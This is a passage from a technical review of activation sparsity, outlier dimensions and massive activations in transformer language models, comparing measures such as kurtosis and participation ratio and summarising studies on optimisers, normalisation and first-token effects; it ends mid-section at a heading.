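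Newer models show the same trend. In *BitSparse*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2026) tracked a 162-million-parameter model that uses ReLU², which squares the output of ReLU. The share of activations that were zero rose quickly from about 50 to 82 per cent. In Nemotron-H, a pretrained 8-billion-parameter model that also uses ReLU², they measured 92.7 per cent zeros. This share varied little across 256 batches of text and was at least 91.7 per cent in each.

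The change can happen early and at different times in different layers. In the models of Cetin and colleagues, the counts settled after about 1,000 training steps. Wild and Anderson saw activity per token drop first in the last layer and then in the layers below it, roughly in order. In their first layer, 84 per cent of neurons were active in the first batch but had switched off altogether by the end of training.

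A low active fraction is not evidence that a network has learned neurons specialised for features of the data, because Li and colleagues found that zeros also appear without meaningful data. When they trained an image model on completely random labels, fewer than 10 per cent of the neurons in every layer were active. Zeros also emerged with random images, and with a stream of random examples that never repeated.

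#### Weights that drift downwards

Shvetsov and colleagues trace the zeros to the first steps of training. At that point, the weights after a neuron are random, so an active neuron pushes the network's output in a random direction. On average this increases the error, and larger activations increase it more. Gradient descent therefore tends to reduce positive activations.

Training reduces the number of active neurons partly by making weights negative. ReLU outputs are never negative, so lower weights in the next layer reduce the inputs to its neurons, and more of those inputs fall below zero. Shvetsov and colleagues prove that training initially pushes weights in this direction for ReLU and two common loss functions. They observe the same drift with GELU and SiLU, and also when they train on random numbers.

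Normalisation that subtracts the mean counteracts the drift. In a ResNet with this kind of normalisation, only 44 per cent of the inputs to ReLU were negative, compared with 89 per cent in a small GPT model. The proof applies strictly only at initialisation, so it explains the initial rise in zeros better than their final number.

#### Flat minima

*Towards the Connection between Activation Sparsity and Flat Minima* gives an account that covers all of training. Flatness here describes the loss surface (how the model's error changes with its weights), not the activations.

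The argument starts with a single token in a ReLU layer. Let x be the FFN's input vector, and let g be the rate at which the loss changes with a neuron's activation. If the neuron is active, the squared gradient of the loss with respect to its incoming weights is ‖x‖² × g². If it is inactive, small changes to those weights do nothing and the gradient is zero. Adding up over the layer gives

total squared gradient = number of active neurons × average of ‖x‖²g² over the active neurons

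The paper proves that the expected total equals a quantity it calls augmented flatness, which is calculated from second derivatives of the loss and is lower on flatter surfaces. Rearranging gives

number of active neurons = augmented flatness ÷ average of ‖x‖²g²

where both sides are averages over the training data. With several tokens, which share the same weights, the result holds for an equivalent network that has a separate copy of the weights for each token.

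The equation holds throughout training, and even before the first step, so it does not by itself explain why the number of active neurons falls. That depends on how the two quantities on the right change. In an image transformer, augmented flatness rose during training, meaning the loss surface became sharper by this measure, but zeros still became more common because the denominator rose faster. The paper acknowledges that it cannot explain this theoretically.

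Late in training on ImageNet-1K, a standard set of labelled photographs, more neurons became active again. The paper's hypothesis is that the scaling factors in layer normalisation shrink, which makes the FFN's inputs smaller and slows the growth of the denominator. Keeping these factors at 1 or above, along with two other modifications, reduced the active fraction on test images from 8.7 to 5.5 per cent. A run without this restriction improved much less, which supports the hypothesis, but that run also used different training settings.

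The same paper reports an active fraction of 29.9 per cent for an unmodified T5-Base, about eleven times the average that Li and colleagues found for the same architecture. The architecture alone evidently does not determine the count from a given training run.

### Few active neurons or uneven activation

A low active fraction and an uneven distribution are separate properties. Suppose two layers each have eight neurons. Layer C has activations (1, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0), so only two neurons are active, and their activations are equal. Layer D has activations (8, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1), so all eight neurons are active, but one accounts for more than half of the total activation.

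| Measure | Layer C | Layer D |
|---|---|---|
| Active fraction | 25% | 100% |
| PR | 2 | 1.23 |
| PR ÷ number of active neurons | 1 | 0.15 |

Layer C has few active neurons, but their activations are equal in size. Every neuron in layer D is active, but one of them accounts for 90 per cent of the energy, so D has the lower participation ratio (PR).

The ratio in the last row measures evenness among only the active neurons, and is 1 when they are all equally active. For Gaussian values passed through ReLU, it is about 1/3, because half the neurons are active and PR is one sixth of the layer's width. Multiplying by a second Gaussian value, as in a gated FFN, lowers the ratio to about 1/9. Reporting it alongside the active fraction shows whether a drop in PR comes from fewer active neurons or from less even activation among them.

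ReLU² can concentrate activations in fewer neurons without reducing the number that are active. For example, squaring (4, 2, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0) leaves four neurons active but lowers PR from 1.77 to 1.14. In the small GPT model of Shvetsov and colleagues, about 16 per cent of neurons were active with ReLU², compared with 11 per cent with ReLU. Yet in one training run, the largest activation in the second layer was above 1,000 with ReLU² and about 42 with ReLU.

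## Outlier dimensions and the choice of coordinates

Rotating a vector changes its concentration but not its length. The nonlinear function fixes the coordinates inside the FFN, but almost nothing in the architecture fixes them in the residual stream. Trained models still have outlier dimensions there, mostly the same ones for every input, so something in training must single them out.

### What a random rotation does

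After a random rotation, the expected kurtosis (without centring) of a vector with d coordinates is 3d/(d + 2), whatever it was before. The table shows three very different vectors with 1,280 coordinates:

| Vector | Kurtosis before | PR before | Kurtosis after | PR after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One active coordinate | 1,280 | 1 | About 3 | About 427 |
| All coordinates 1 or −1 | 1 | 1,280 | About 3 | About 427 |
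| 427 coordinates 1 or −1, the rest 0 | 3 | 427 | About 3 | About 427 |

For a single vector of this width, the kurtosis after rotation has a standard deviation of about 0.14. A much larger difference between the original and rotated kurtosis shows that the original coordinates are special. Experimenters can run this test without retraining by rotating the recorded vectors.

Rotating a whole model, as in the earlier thought experiment, also helps with quantisation, which stores numbers with fewer bits. An outlier widens the range that those bits have to cover, leaving little precision for the other values. *QuaRot* (2024) describes a method that removes the outliers by merging rotations into a model's weights, without changing the output.

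### Why arbitrary coordinates should give a kurtosis of 3

In *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, Elhage and colleagues use kurtosis to test whether the residual stream's coordinates are arbitrary. If the coordinates are arbitrary, each feature the model represents should lie along a random direction, which can be generated by drawing d independent Gaussian numbers and rescaling the resulting vector to length 1. A token's vector is a weighted sum of feature directions, and a sum of independent Gaussians is also Gaussian, so its coordinates should have a kurtosis of about 3.

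An outlier dimension requires a component that is both large and aligned with a coordinate. A strong feature alone is not enough to raise the kurtosis, because in a stream of 1,280 dimensions, a feature along a random direction contributes only about 1/√1,280, or 2.8 per cent, of its size to a typical coordinate. The experiments mainly address the alignment.

An average kurtosis well above 3 over many tokens shows that the coordinates are special, but a value of 3 does not show that they are arbitrary. Elhage and colleagues point out that features could line up with the coordinates and still have Gaussian activations, though they think this is unlikely because many features are probably active only rarely. The last vector in the table also has a kurtosis of 3, even though two thirds of its coordinates are exactly zero, which would almost never happen in randomly chosen coordinates.

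### Testing normalisation and numerical precision

Elhage and colleagues studied a 200-million-parameter model with 1,280 residual dimensions. They counted a dimension as an outlier if its absolute value ever exceeded 6 in a batch of 131,072 tokens. A typical layer had 20 to 60 such dimensions, or 1.6 to 4.7 per cent of the total. A single large value qualifies a dimension, so the count does not show how often each dimension is large. Average kurtosis, which needs no threshold, was far above 3 in the original coordinates and almost exactly 3 after a random rotation.

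Layer normalisation does not seem to cause outlier dimensions, though it was an obvious candidate because it subtracts the mean of the coordinates and then multiplies each coordinate by its own learned scale. Elhage and colleagues replaced it with a version that has one scale for the whole vector and does not subtract the mean. The model performed just as well, and its activations were, if anything, more heavy-tailed.

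The other possible cause was numerical precision. Computers lose small differences when they add numbers of very different sizes, so a model might benefit from keeping large and small features in separate coordinates. But when Elhage and colleagues rotated the weights of the trained model, its loss barely changed. They then trained two new models with fixed random rotations between the residual stream and the layers. One used the same rotation everywhere, while the other used a different rotation for each read from or write to the stream.

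| Model | Kurtosis in the residual stream | Kurtosis in the coordinates the layers use |
|---|---|---|
| No added rotation | Far above 3 | The same coordinates |
| Shared rotation | About 3 | Far above 3 |
| Independent rotations | About 3 | Slightly above 3, mainly in early layers |

Both models learned as well as the original, so the outliers are not necessary for good performance at this scale. The outliers appeared in whichever coordinates the layers computed in, and they largely disappeared when the layers shared no coordinates. A single layer seems to have only a small effect, but the effect grows when many layers compute in the same coordinates.

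This left Adam, the optimiser that updated the weights, as the main suspect. Elhage and colleagues did not claim to have proved its role.

### Why Adam depends on the coordinates

Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) changes the weights in proportion to the gradient of the loss. Adam also adjusts the size of the step for each weight separately:

step = learning rate × m ÷ (√v + ε)

Here, m is a running average of the weight's gradient, v is a running average of the squared gradient, and ε is a small constant. On the first step, after Adam's standard correction for starting these averages at zero, m ÷ √v is either 1 or −1 for every weight with a non-zero gradient.

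For example, suppose a model has two weights with a gradient of (1, 0). Ignoring the learning rate and ε, both SGD and Adam take a step of length 1 along the first coordinate. If we rotate the coordinates by 45 degrees, the gradient becomes (0.71, 0.71). SGD still takes the same step, but Adam's step becomes (1, 1), with length 1.41. Adam therefore treats the coordinate directions differently from other directions, even if the network does not.

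Kaul and colleagues tested this explanation by training small GPT-2 models with different optimisers. They also designed OrthoAdam, which rotates each gradient with a fixed random matrix, computes Adam's running averages in the rotated coordinates, and rotates the resulting step back. The steps are still adaptive, as in Adam, but are no longer tied to the model's own coordinates.

Some runs also changed the softmax function in the attention blocks. Ordinary softmax makes the attention weights add up to 1, so a head must attend to something even when its output isn't useful. In that case, heads often attend to the first token, which is available to every later token. The replacement, softmax-1, adds 1 to the denominator, so a head can give little attention to every token.

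| Optimiser | Normalisation scale | Attention | Kurtosis | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adam | One per coordinate | Softmax-1 | 230 | 26.6 |
| Adam | One for the vector | Softmax-1 | 140 | 26.6 |
| RMSProp | One for the vector | Softmax-1 | 71 | 27.4 |
| SGD with momentum | One for the vector | Softmax-1 | 5.0 | 25.3 |
| SGD | One for the vector | Softmax-1 | 3.2 | 33.4 |
| OrthoAdam | One for the vector | Softmax-1 | 3.0 | 26.8 |
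| OrthoAdam | One for the vector | Softmax | 323 | 27.3 |
| OrthoAdam | One per coordinate | Softmax-1 | 381 | 26.7 |

RMSProp, like Adam, adapts the step for each weight. The two SGD runs lasted eight times as long as the others because SGD learns more slowly, so their perplexities are not directly comparable with the rest. The OrthoAdam run is stronger evidence because it reduced kurtosis from 140 to 3.0 with the same amount of training and nearly the same perplexity.

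The last two rows show that changing the optimiser is not enough. Even with OrthoAdam, kurtosis is above 300 if the model uses ordinary softmax or a separate normalisation scale for each coordinate.

### The first token and the others

Kaul and colleagues also trained larger and longer runs, and reported kurtosis separately for the first token and for later ones. In models with about 130 million parameters, the results were:

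| Change | GPT-2, first token | GPT-2, later tokens | Llama 2, first token | Llama 2, later tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 514.9 | 141.5 | 435.0 | 170.0 |
| Softmax-1 | 175.4 | 144.2 | 208.2 | 181.2 |
| OrthoAdam | 446.4 | 20.2 | 435.8 | 169.5 |
| Both | 10.1 | 7.3 | 4.2 | 6.9 |

In GPT-2, softmax-1 mainly affects the first token and OrthoAdam mainly affects the others. Kaul and colleagues conclude that attention to the first token and outlier dimensions are unrelated problems that need separate solutions. The Llama 2 results fit this conclusion less well, because OrthoAdam alone makes almost no difference but lowers kurtosis for later tokens from 181.2 to 6.9 when added to softmax-1. The two causes appear to interact in that architecture.

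The effect of both changes also persisted after Kaul and colleagues fine-tuned the 130-million-parameter GPT-2 models to follow instructions. Kurtosis in the standard model was then 564.75 for the first token and 69.31 on average, compared with 2.97 and 2.96 in the modified model.

The gap between the first token and the rest is just as clear in the widely used Llama-3.1-8B, where Kaul and colleagues measured a kurtosis of 1,227 for the first token and 55 on average. The model's residual stream has 4,096 dimensions, so these values correspond to PRs of about 3 and 74. A study that averages over all tokens should therefore report the first token separately or leave it out.

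### Kurtosis over many tokens

He, Noci and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding and Minimising Outlier Features in Transformer Training*, use a different kurtosis. They call the coordinates of the residual stream "neurons", and first compute each coordinate's root-mean-square activation over n tokens:

sⱼ = √(average of aⱼ² over the tokens)

They then compute the kurtosis of s₁ to s_d without centring. This can separate cases that look the same when each token has its own score:

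| Data | Average kurtosis of one token's vector | Kurtosis of the root-mean-square activations |
|---|---|---|
| Table A, where each neuron fires for a different input | 4 | 1 |
| Table B, where one neuron fires for every input | 4 | 4 |
| Independent Gaussian activations of equal spread | 3 | 1 |

The measure by He and colleagues is therefore better for detecting coordinates that are large on many inputs. Its baseline for unstructured activations is 1 instead of 3, so the same value means different things in the two studies.

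A high kurtosis doesn't mean that a coordinate is always large. Suppose 1,000 coordinates have a size of 1 for each of 1,000 tokens, except that one coordinate reaches 1,000 for a single token. That coordinate's root-mean-square activation is about 32, which raises the kurtosis across coordinates to about 250. Removing the first token, or computing the median size of each coordinate, would show whether a few tokens are responsible.

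#### Similar tokens and high kurtosis

He and colleagues relate their kurtosis to how similar the vectors of different tokens are. Once the activations are scaled so that their average square is 1,

Σ(inner products of tokens)² = n²d × kurtosis + Σ(inner products of different coordinates)²

The left side includes each token's product with itself. It grows as the tokens' vectors become more alike, so one of the two terms on the right must also grow. Kurtosis can be high as a result, but it doesn't have to be. If every token has the same vector of ones, kurtosis is still 1 and the other term accounts for the whole increase.

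Kurtosis and the average similarity between tokens rose together in a 1.2-billion-parameter model. In the second layer, kurtosis peaked above 1,000 and similarity peaked above 0.8, out of a maximum of 1, at similar points in training.

#### Changing the block and the optimiser

He et al. designed an Outlier Protected block without normalisation layers. To keep training stable, the block scales down what each attention block and FFN adds to the residual stream, and limits the size of the scores that determine attention weights. A model with 1.2 billion parameters using this block reached a perplexity of 13.9, the same as a standard model. In models with 7 billion parameters, average kurtosis exceeded 600 with the standard block but stayed below 10 with the new one, even though both used AdamW, a variant of Adam.

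They also changed the optimiser in models with 125 million parameters. The table gives the average kurtosis as they altered the training settings one after another:

| Training settings | Standard block | Outlier Protected block |
|---|---|---|
| Default | 25.6 | 3.6 |
| No dropout | 46.7 | 7.1 |
| Higher learning rate as well | 61.4 | 12.0 |
| Larger ε as well | 43.6 | 6.0 |
| SOAP instead of AdamW, original ε | 5.1 | 1.2 |

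Dropout randomly switches off activations during training. A larger ε makes Adam's steps less dependent on each weight's gradient history. It can also slow learning considerably, as it did in the standard 7-billion-parameter model while bringing kurtosis below 10. SOAP, which applies AdamW in rotated coordinates derived from the gradients, lowered kurtosis with both blocks and gave the best perplexity for each.

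### More than one cause

Adam is an important cause of outlier dimensions, but it is neither necessary nor sufficient. The Outlier Protected block has few outliers when trained with AdamW, while Kaul and colleagues got large outliers without ordinary Adam when they gave each coordinate its own normalisation scale. Their result also weakens the case for ruling out layer normalisation as a cause. Elhage and colleagues replaced layer normalisation only in models trained with Adam, which could have produced the outliers by itself.

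*Outlier-Safe Pre-Training for Robust 4-Bit Quantization of Large Language Models* (Park, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested Muon, an optimiser that does not adapt the step size for each weight separately. The gradient matrix can be written as UΣVᵀ, where Σ contains the singular values, and Muon uses UVᵀ as the direction of the step. Rotating the gradient rotates the step in the same way, so Muon does not favour any coordinates.

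Even so, Muon alone did not prevent outliers in models with 1.4 billion parameters:

| Training method | Excess kurtosis |
|---|---|
| Adam | 1,818.56 |
| Muon, with Adam for the embeddings | 1,575.12 |
| Muon for the embeddings too | 361.35 |
| Muon, one normalisation scale and an embedding projection | 0.04 |

The embeddings are the vectors the model looks up for each token, and the projection is a learned matrix that can spread any outliers in them over many coordinates. With only one of these two additions, excess kurtosis was 66.69 or 703.23, depending on which was used. Only the full combination kept excess kurtosis near zero throughout training, including in a one-trillion-token run. Many attention heads in the model trained with it still focused on the first token, so such attention does not have to produce very large activations.

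These results matter for current models because developers no longer train all of them with Adam. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists GLM-5 and DeepSeek-V4 among the models trained with Muon, and *Can Muon Fine-tune Adam-Pretrained Models?* (2026) adds Kimi K2, which was trained with a variant of Muon. The latter paper notes that developers usually still use Adam for embeddings. A model trained with Muon may therefore still have outliers in its residual stream.

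### Outliers in current architectures

Some recent models replace softmax attention with linear attention, which summarises earlier tokens in a fixed-size state instead of comparing each token with all of them. In *Dissecting Outlier Dynamics in LLM NVFP4 Pretraining*, Dong, Fan and colleagues (2026) compared the two types of attention during training. The excess kurtosis of the weights levelled off above 2 in Qwen3-1.7B (softmax attention) and near 1.1 in GLA-1.3B (linear attention).

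The evidence on activations is less consistent. Dong and colleagues report lower activation kurtosis in GLA than in Qwen2.5, but when they compared GLA with Qwen3 during training, kurtosis fluctuated to a similar degree in both models. GLA also had local spikes when they computed kurtosis on blocks of 16 by 16 values. The models differ in more than their attention, so comparing them cannot isolate the effect of attention.

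Dong and colleagues also found that large values moved between coordinates early in training and later settled in a few fixed ones. They attribute outliers within the FFN to SwiGLU. If a neuron's gate and linear weights point in similar directions, its gate and linear projections become large together, and doubling a large FFN input can roughly quadruple the neuron's activation.

Other changes to the architecture reduce the largest activations without eliminating them. In small models, *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) reports these average maximum values:

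| Architecture | Largest hidden value |
|---|---|
| Softmax attention | 74.9 |
| Softmax attention with a gate | 36.2 |
| Hybrid | 97.9 |
| Hybrid with attention residuals | 38.9 |

Attention residuals give each layer a weighted sum of earlier layers' outputs instead of adding them all equally. *Attention Sinks and Outliers in Attention Residuals* (2026) reports that its modified design had 95.9 per cent lower average kurtosis than ordinary attention residuals, which suggests that there is still considerable room to improve the ordinary design. A lower maximum activation does not prove that activations are less concentrated, because the maximum also depends on their overall scale.

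Giving the model a separate channel for its output does not solve the problem either. In *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust* (2026), a standard model with 160 million parameters had an excess kurtosis of 81, and the same dimension was the largest in 54 per cent of its layers. When the researchers added a protected channel from which the model read its predictions, that channel developed a smaller outlier in the same dimension during training.

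### What happens when outliers are removed

An outlier that is large for every token may carry little information about the text, but the model can still depend on it. *Quantizing Recurrent Language Models Is Easier Than You Think* (2026) tests this in models with 1.3 billion parameters. Deleting the dominant coordinate from the input to a softmax model's attention blocks raised perplexity from 15.66 to 448.70, while replacing it with its average over tokens raised perplexity only to 16.89. The model evidently relied on a large value in that coordinate but hardly used its variation between tokens. Deletion did much less damage in models with recurrent alternatives to softmax attention.

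Replacing a coordinate with its mean is more harmful when the large value belongs to only one token. In *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models*, Su, Sun and colleagues (2026) set the four largest coordinates of the first token to zero before each softmax attention layer. Across six hybrid models, average accuracy on ten tasks fell from 51.6 to 29.4 per cent. In the two models with further controls, setting four random coordinates to zero had almost no effect, but replacing the largest ones with each coordinate's mean still made the models worse at retrieving information from a text. The mean probably preserves a coordinate that is large for every token but removes most of a spike that occurs on only one.

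## Comparing layers and reading a sudden change

Plots of concentration against depth often contain an abrupt jump or drop at one layer. Before looking for a cause, an experimenter has to check that the scores on either side are comparable. Even if they are, a single coordinate or token position can greatly change a layer's average while nearly all the other activations stay the same.

### Rules for a fair comparison

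When comparing layers, the scores should all come from the same kind of vector. The residual stream carries forward what earlier layers added, while an FFN's output is only that layer's own contribution. If one layer adds a huge value to some coordinate, a plot of the residual stream can show a plateau of high concentration over many layers, while a plot of FFN outputs shows a spike at that layer only. It is also misleading to compare values from before the nonlinear function in one layer with values from after it in another, since ReLU alone halves the participation ratio (PR) of Gaussian values.

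In most models every layer has the same width, so raw PR values can be compared across layers. Comparisons between models, or between a layer's activations and its output, need a correction such as dividing PR by the width.

Comparisons should also use the same tokens and treat the first token of each text separately. Suppose the first token of every text has a kurtosis of 1,000 in some layer and every later token has 50. The average is 145 for texts of ten tokens but 51 for texts of 1,000, even though the first token and the later tokens have the same kurtosis in both.

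Different model families also cut text into different tokens. In *Measuring Maximum Activations in Open Large Language Models*, Chen, Tian and colleagues (2026) used the same 5,000 text samples, about 19.5 million tokens, for all 24 of their main models and let each model tokenise them in its own way. When they repeated the measurement for four of the models on subsets of 1,000 samples, the standard deviation of the largest activation was up to 10 per cent of its mean. A difference of that size between two layers may be sampling noise, so it is worth checking on several sets of text before trying to explain it.

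A layer's depth can be measured from the input, from the output, or as a fraction of the model's total layers. Layer 20 is 83 per cent of the way through a 24-layer model and 42 per cent of the way through a 48-layer one. A pattern tied to relative depth would move from layer 20 in the first model to layer 40 in the second. A pattern tied to the output might instead stay four layers from the end, which would put it at layer 44 in the second model. If the study includes models of different depths, plotting the same curves against absolute and relative depth shows which scale lines them up.

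### Profiles from input to output

Chen and colleagues recorded the largest absolute activation at six types of location in each model, including the residual stream, the FFN outputs and the gate values. In 22 of the 24 models, the overall maximum was in the residual stream. The residual stream's maximum followed one of two broad patterns across layers. In Qwen2.5 and GPT-OSS, it jumps in an early or middle layer and then stays high over many layers. In Qwen3.5 and Gemma, it builds up gradually and often peaks late. They present these patterns as a qualitative description, and the depth of the peak varied even within a model family.

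The peaks varied more in height than in shape, ranging from 122 in the smallest Qwen3.5 model to 696,320 in Gemma 3 27B. Instruction tuning changed Qwen2.5's profile mainly in the late layers and left the high plateau in the middle almost unchanged, so a base model and its chat version may differ near the output for reasons unrelated to the text.

A vector can have a large peak without being highly concentrated, because its other activations may also be large. Under a widely used criterion, a value therefore counts as a massive activation only if it exceeds 100 and is more than 1,000 times the median size. Qwen2.5-1.5B does not meet the second condition, because its peak of 7,968 is only 573 times the median size in the same vector, 13.9. Chen and colleagues describe these activations as large but relatively dense.

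That description is misleading about how the energy is shared. If the rest of the model's 1,536 coordinates were roughly Gaussian, the largest one would still hold about 99 per cent of the energy. In a vector of d coordinates, one value holds half the energy once it reaches about 1.5√d times the median, which is a ratio of only 58 here. The criterion is much stricter than that, and the paper does not seem to apply it consistently. It counts 20 of the 24 models as passing, but one of them, Gemma 2 2B, has a ratio of 59 based on the peak and median in the paper's table.

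*Hidden Dynamics of Massive Activations in Transformer Training* (Gallego-Feliciano, McClendon and colleagues, 2025) tracked the ratio of the largest value in a layer to the median across all its tokens, in nine Pythia models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters. None of the models had massive activations at initialisation. After training, the ratio was much higher in the middle layers than in the first one to three or the last one or two. In the shallow and deep layers, the ratio typically rose early in training and then declined, while in most middle layers it was still rising at the last checkpoint, so the contrast between layers depends on when training stopped.

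*When Does Sparsity Mitigate the Curse of Depth in LLMs* (Muhtar, Song and colleagues, 2026) measured lifetime concentration in trained models with 16 and 32 layers, and found higher kurtosis in early layers than in deep ones. It computed the kurtosis of each coordinate of a layer's output across tokens, then averaged over coordinates. This measure can fall with depth while population concentration rises, so the result need not contradict the previous one.

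If a coordinate's value is 1,000 for every token, plus Gaussian noise, its kurtosis across tokens is 3, because the formula subtracts the coordinate's mean. But the kurtosis can approach 4,096 if the coordinate is huge for only one token in 4,096. Averaging over a layer's 1,536 coordinates hides much of this effect, since one such coordinate raises the average by less than 3.

Muhtar and colleagues suggest that low kurtosis in the deep layers is a sign that those layers learn less effectively. A simpler possible explanation is that the residual stream adds up more contributions with depth, and sums of many roughly independent terms tend towards a Gaussian. The models had also trained for only about 1,500 steps, so the result may not carry over to fully trained models.

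Shvetsov and colleagues measured the range of activations (the largest minus the smallest) inside the FFN of each layer in six pretrained models. In GPT-2 and BERT, an early layer had a range 9 to 12 times that of the median layer. In the other four, all vision models, no layer's range exceeded 4 times the median.

This statistic compares whole layers, and it would also be ten times higher if every activation in a layer were ten times larger. Shvetsov and colleagues' more detailed measurements in a small GPT model make a general increase in scale less likely there. In the model's early layers, the inputs to the FFN ranged from about −5 to 5 on average, while the largest activations averaged 42. The researchers conclude that a few tokens' vectors line up with particular rows of the first linear map. They suspect tokens with a special function, such as the first token, but the range for a whole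 layer doesn't show which token is responsible.

The four profiles describe different quantities:

| Study | Vector | Statistic | Where it is high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | Mostly the residual stream | Largest value | From an early or middle layer onwards, or late |
| Gallego-Feliciano and colleagues | Residual stream | Largest value ÷ median | Middle layers |
| Muhtar and colleagues | Layer output | Kurtosis of each coordinate across tokens | Early layers |
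| Shvetsov and colleagues | FFN activations | Range | An early layer in language models |

### How massive activations form and disappear

The plateau in the residual stream has a fairly complete explanation in Llama and Qwen models. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) traced massive activations from the layer that creates them to the layer that removes them.

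The process starts with the first token. It can attend only to itself, so an attention block does the same linear calculation on its vector in every text, and the early blocks turn that vector towards one particular direction. The token's identity hardly matters, because when Sun and colleagues placed each item in the vocabulary at the start of a text, more than 98 per cent of them produced massive activations in each of seven models. The same items rarely did so in later positions. Full stops and newlines can reach a similar state because they attend mainly to themselves in the early layers.

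An early FFN then amplifies the vector. For these tokens, Swish leaves its input almost unchanged, so each activation is close to the product of two linear functions, g × u. In the neurons that matter most, the weights for g and u point in nearly the same direction, and the product behaves like a square. For an affected coordinate k, the FFN's output is approximately

output in coordinate k ≈ λₖ × (s · h)² = λₖ × d × cos²θ

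where h is the normalised input, s is a fixed direction of length 1, λₖ is a large constant and θ is the angle between h and s. The last step uses the fact that normalisation gives h a length of √d. With 4,096 coordinates, cos²θ averages 1/4,096 for a randomly oriented vector, so the output is about λₖ. For a vector at 60 degrees to s, cos²θ is 1/4 and the output is 1,024 × λₖ.

All the affected coordinates share nearly the same direction s, so they become large together and keep nearly fixed ratios to one another. Only a few coordinates have a large λₖ, and only a few tokens have vectors close enough to s to make those coordinates large.

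The large values then persist because each block adds its output to the residual stream. At these coordinates, later blocks normally add values 100 to 1,000 times smaller, too small to cancel the large ones. Near the end of the network, one or more blocks add values of similar size and opposite sign, which returns the residual stream to its ordinary range.

The paper numbers attention blocks and FFNs separately. Converted to layers, the changes happen here:

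| Model | Layers | Massive activations appear | They disappear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 32 | Layer 2 | Layer 31 |
| Llama 2 13B | 40 | Layer 4 | Layers 39 and 40 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 28 | Layers 4 and 5 | Layers 27 and 28 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 48 | Layer 5 | Layers 45 to 48 |
| Qwen3 8B | 36 | Layer 7 | Layers 35 and 36 |
| Qwen3 14B | 40 | Layer 7 | Layer 40 |

Massive activations appear 6 to 19 per cent of the way through these models and disappear after 94 per cent or more.

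#### What normalisation does to the large values

Each block in between receives a normalised copy of the residual stream. The models use RMSNorm, which divides a vector by its length and multiplies it by √d. Suppose a vector with 4,096 coordinates has two massive activations, 1,200 and 900, and all its other coordinates have size 1. Normalisation changes the two large values to about 51 and 38 and shrinks the others to about 0.04.

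The normalised vector is sparse, and it would be almost the same for another token with values of 2,400 and 1,800 in the same coordinates, whatever its other values were. Sun and colleagues confirmed this in Llama 2 7B, where vectors that differed before the early FFN pointed in almost the same direction after it. The FFNs in the middle layers should therefore activate much the same neurons for all of these tokens. A list of the strongest neurons could then appear to show a consistent response to content, even though the layer's input retains little of that content.

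In the example, normalisation divides every coordinate by the same number, so PR stays at about 1.9. But the number of coordinates above a fixed threshold of 0.5 falls from all 4,096 to two.

#### Large changes with little effect on prediction

To find out which parts of the design matter, Sun and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter models from scratch, changing one setting at a time:

| Change from the standard model | Largest activation | Perplexity |
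|---|---|---|
| None | 3,818 | 10.1 |
| GELU FFN without a gate | 3,369 | 10.1 |
| Attention blocks instead of FFNs | 637 | 10.8 |
| Extra normalisation after each block | 520 | 9.8 |
| Normalisation of each coordinate separately | 153 | 10.0 |
| No weight decay | 12,275 | 10.4 |
| No training loss on the first 1,024 positions | 38,470 | 10.1 |

Massive activations do not require a gate, consistent with the spikes Shvetsov and colleagues found in models without one. A gated or GELU FFN can produce them in one step, while attention blocks build up smaller ones over several layers.

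In the last column, the largest activation ranges from 153 to 38,470 across models with almost the same perplexity. Its size at a given layer is therefore weak evidence of how much that layer contributes to the model's predictions.

### Four explanations of an abrupt change

Once the comparison is fair, four explanations remain plausible, and more than one can be true of the same layer.

#### A few neurons are large on every input

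The most direct test is to list the ten neurons with the largest activations for each token and compare the lists across unrelated texts. If the same neurons are always large, nearly all ten will match. In a layer of 3,072 neurons with no special structure, two lists would share 0.03 neurons on average. The experimenter should record the activation sizes as well as the ranks.

Another test is to remove the large neurons and recompute the score. Deleting the largest value in each row would empty both tables, so it can't distinguish Table A, where each neuron fires for a different input, from Table B, where one neuron fires for every input. Deleting neuron 1 from every row empties all of B but only one row of A. The deleted neurons should therefore be a fixed set, chosen using other texts.

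Removing large values inevitably raises PR somewhat. Deleting the largest 1 per cent of a Gaussian vector raises its PR by about 12 per cent. In the earlier example of a 3,072-neuron layer where 1 per cent of neurons had ten times the usual spread, deleting those neurons would raise PR from about 40 to about 1,000. Winsorising has a similar purpose, but a cap set separately for each token reduces both constant and selective peaks.

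Simon, Adams and Zou (2026), in *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders*, use a ratio that isolates constant values:

γ = length of the vector of means ÷ length of the vector of standard deviations

The means and standard deviations are taken over tokens, separately for each coordinate. A coordinate with a mean of 1,000 and a standard deviation of 1 has a mean-to-standard-deviation ratio of 1,000. A coordinate that is 1,000 for one token in a thousand and 0 for the rest has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 31.6, so its ratio is only 0.03. Subtracting the mean from every token removes almost all of the first coordinate and hardly changes the second. After ReLU, γ is not zero even without unusual neurons; for example, Gaussian values passed through ReLU have a γ of 0.68.

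Layers differed for this reason in the study's tests of sparse autoencoders, which are networks that rewrite activations as combinations of a few features from a large learned set. Some of these features never activate, and in the protein model ESM3 the share of such dead features ranged from over 80 per cent in early layers to under 20 per cent in later ones. Across 454 combinations of model and layer, γ predicted the share at the start of training well, with rank correlations of 0.82 and 0.89 for two ways in which features can die. When Simon and colleagues removed the constant component in ESM3 by subtracting the mean, the initial share fell from 83 per cent to almost zero, which is evidence that the component caused the dead features there and was not just correlated with them.

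#### Special tokens dominate the average

The first check should be to drop the first token, which takes one line of code. If the sudden change disappears, the remaining tokens contributed little to it. If it persists, the check is worth repeating without full stops, newlines and any special tokens that the tokenizer adds. Plotting the score by position is better still, because it also shows any gradual change over the first few tokens.

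Dropping the first token separates two kinds of outlier that a plot of the largest value cannot. It would greatly reduce the influence of the massive activations that Sun and colleagues traced, which occur on a few tokens, but would barely change the constant coordinates in ESM3, which are large on all tokens.

#### The scale or the vector has changed

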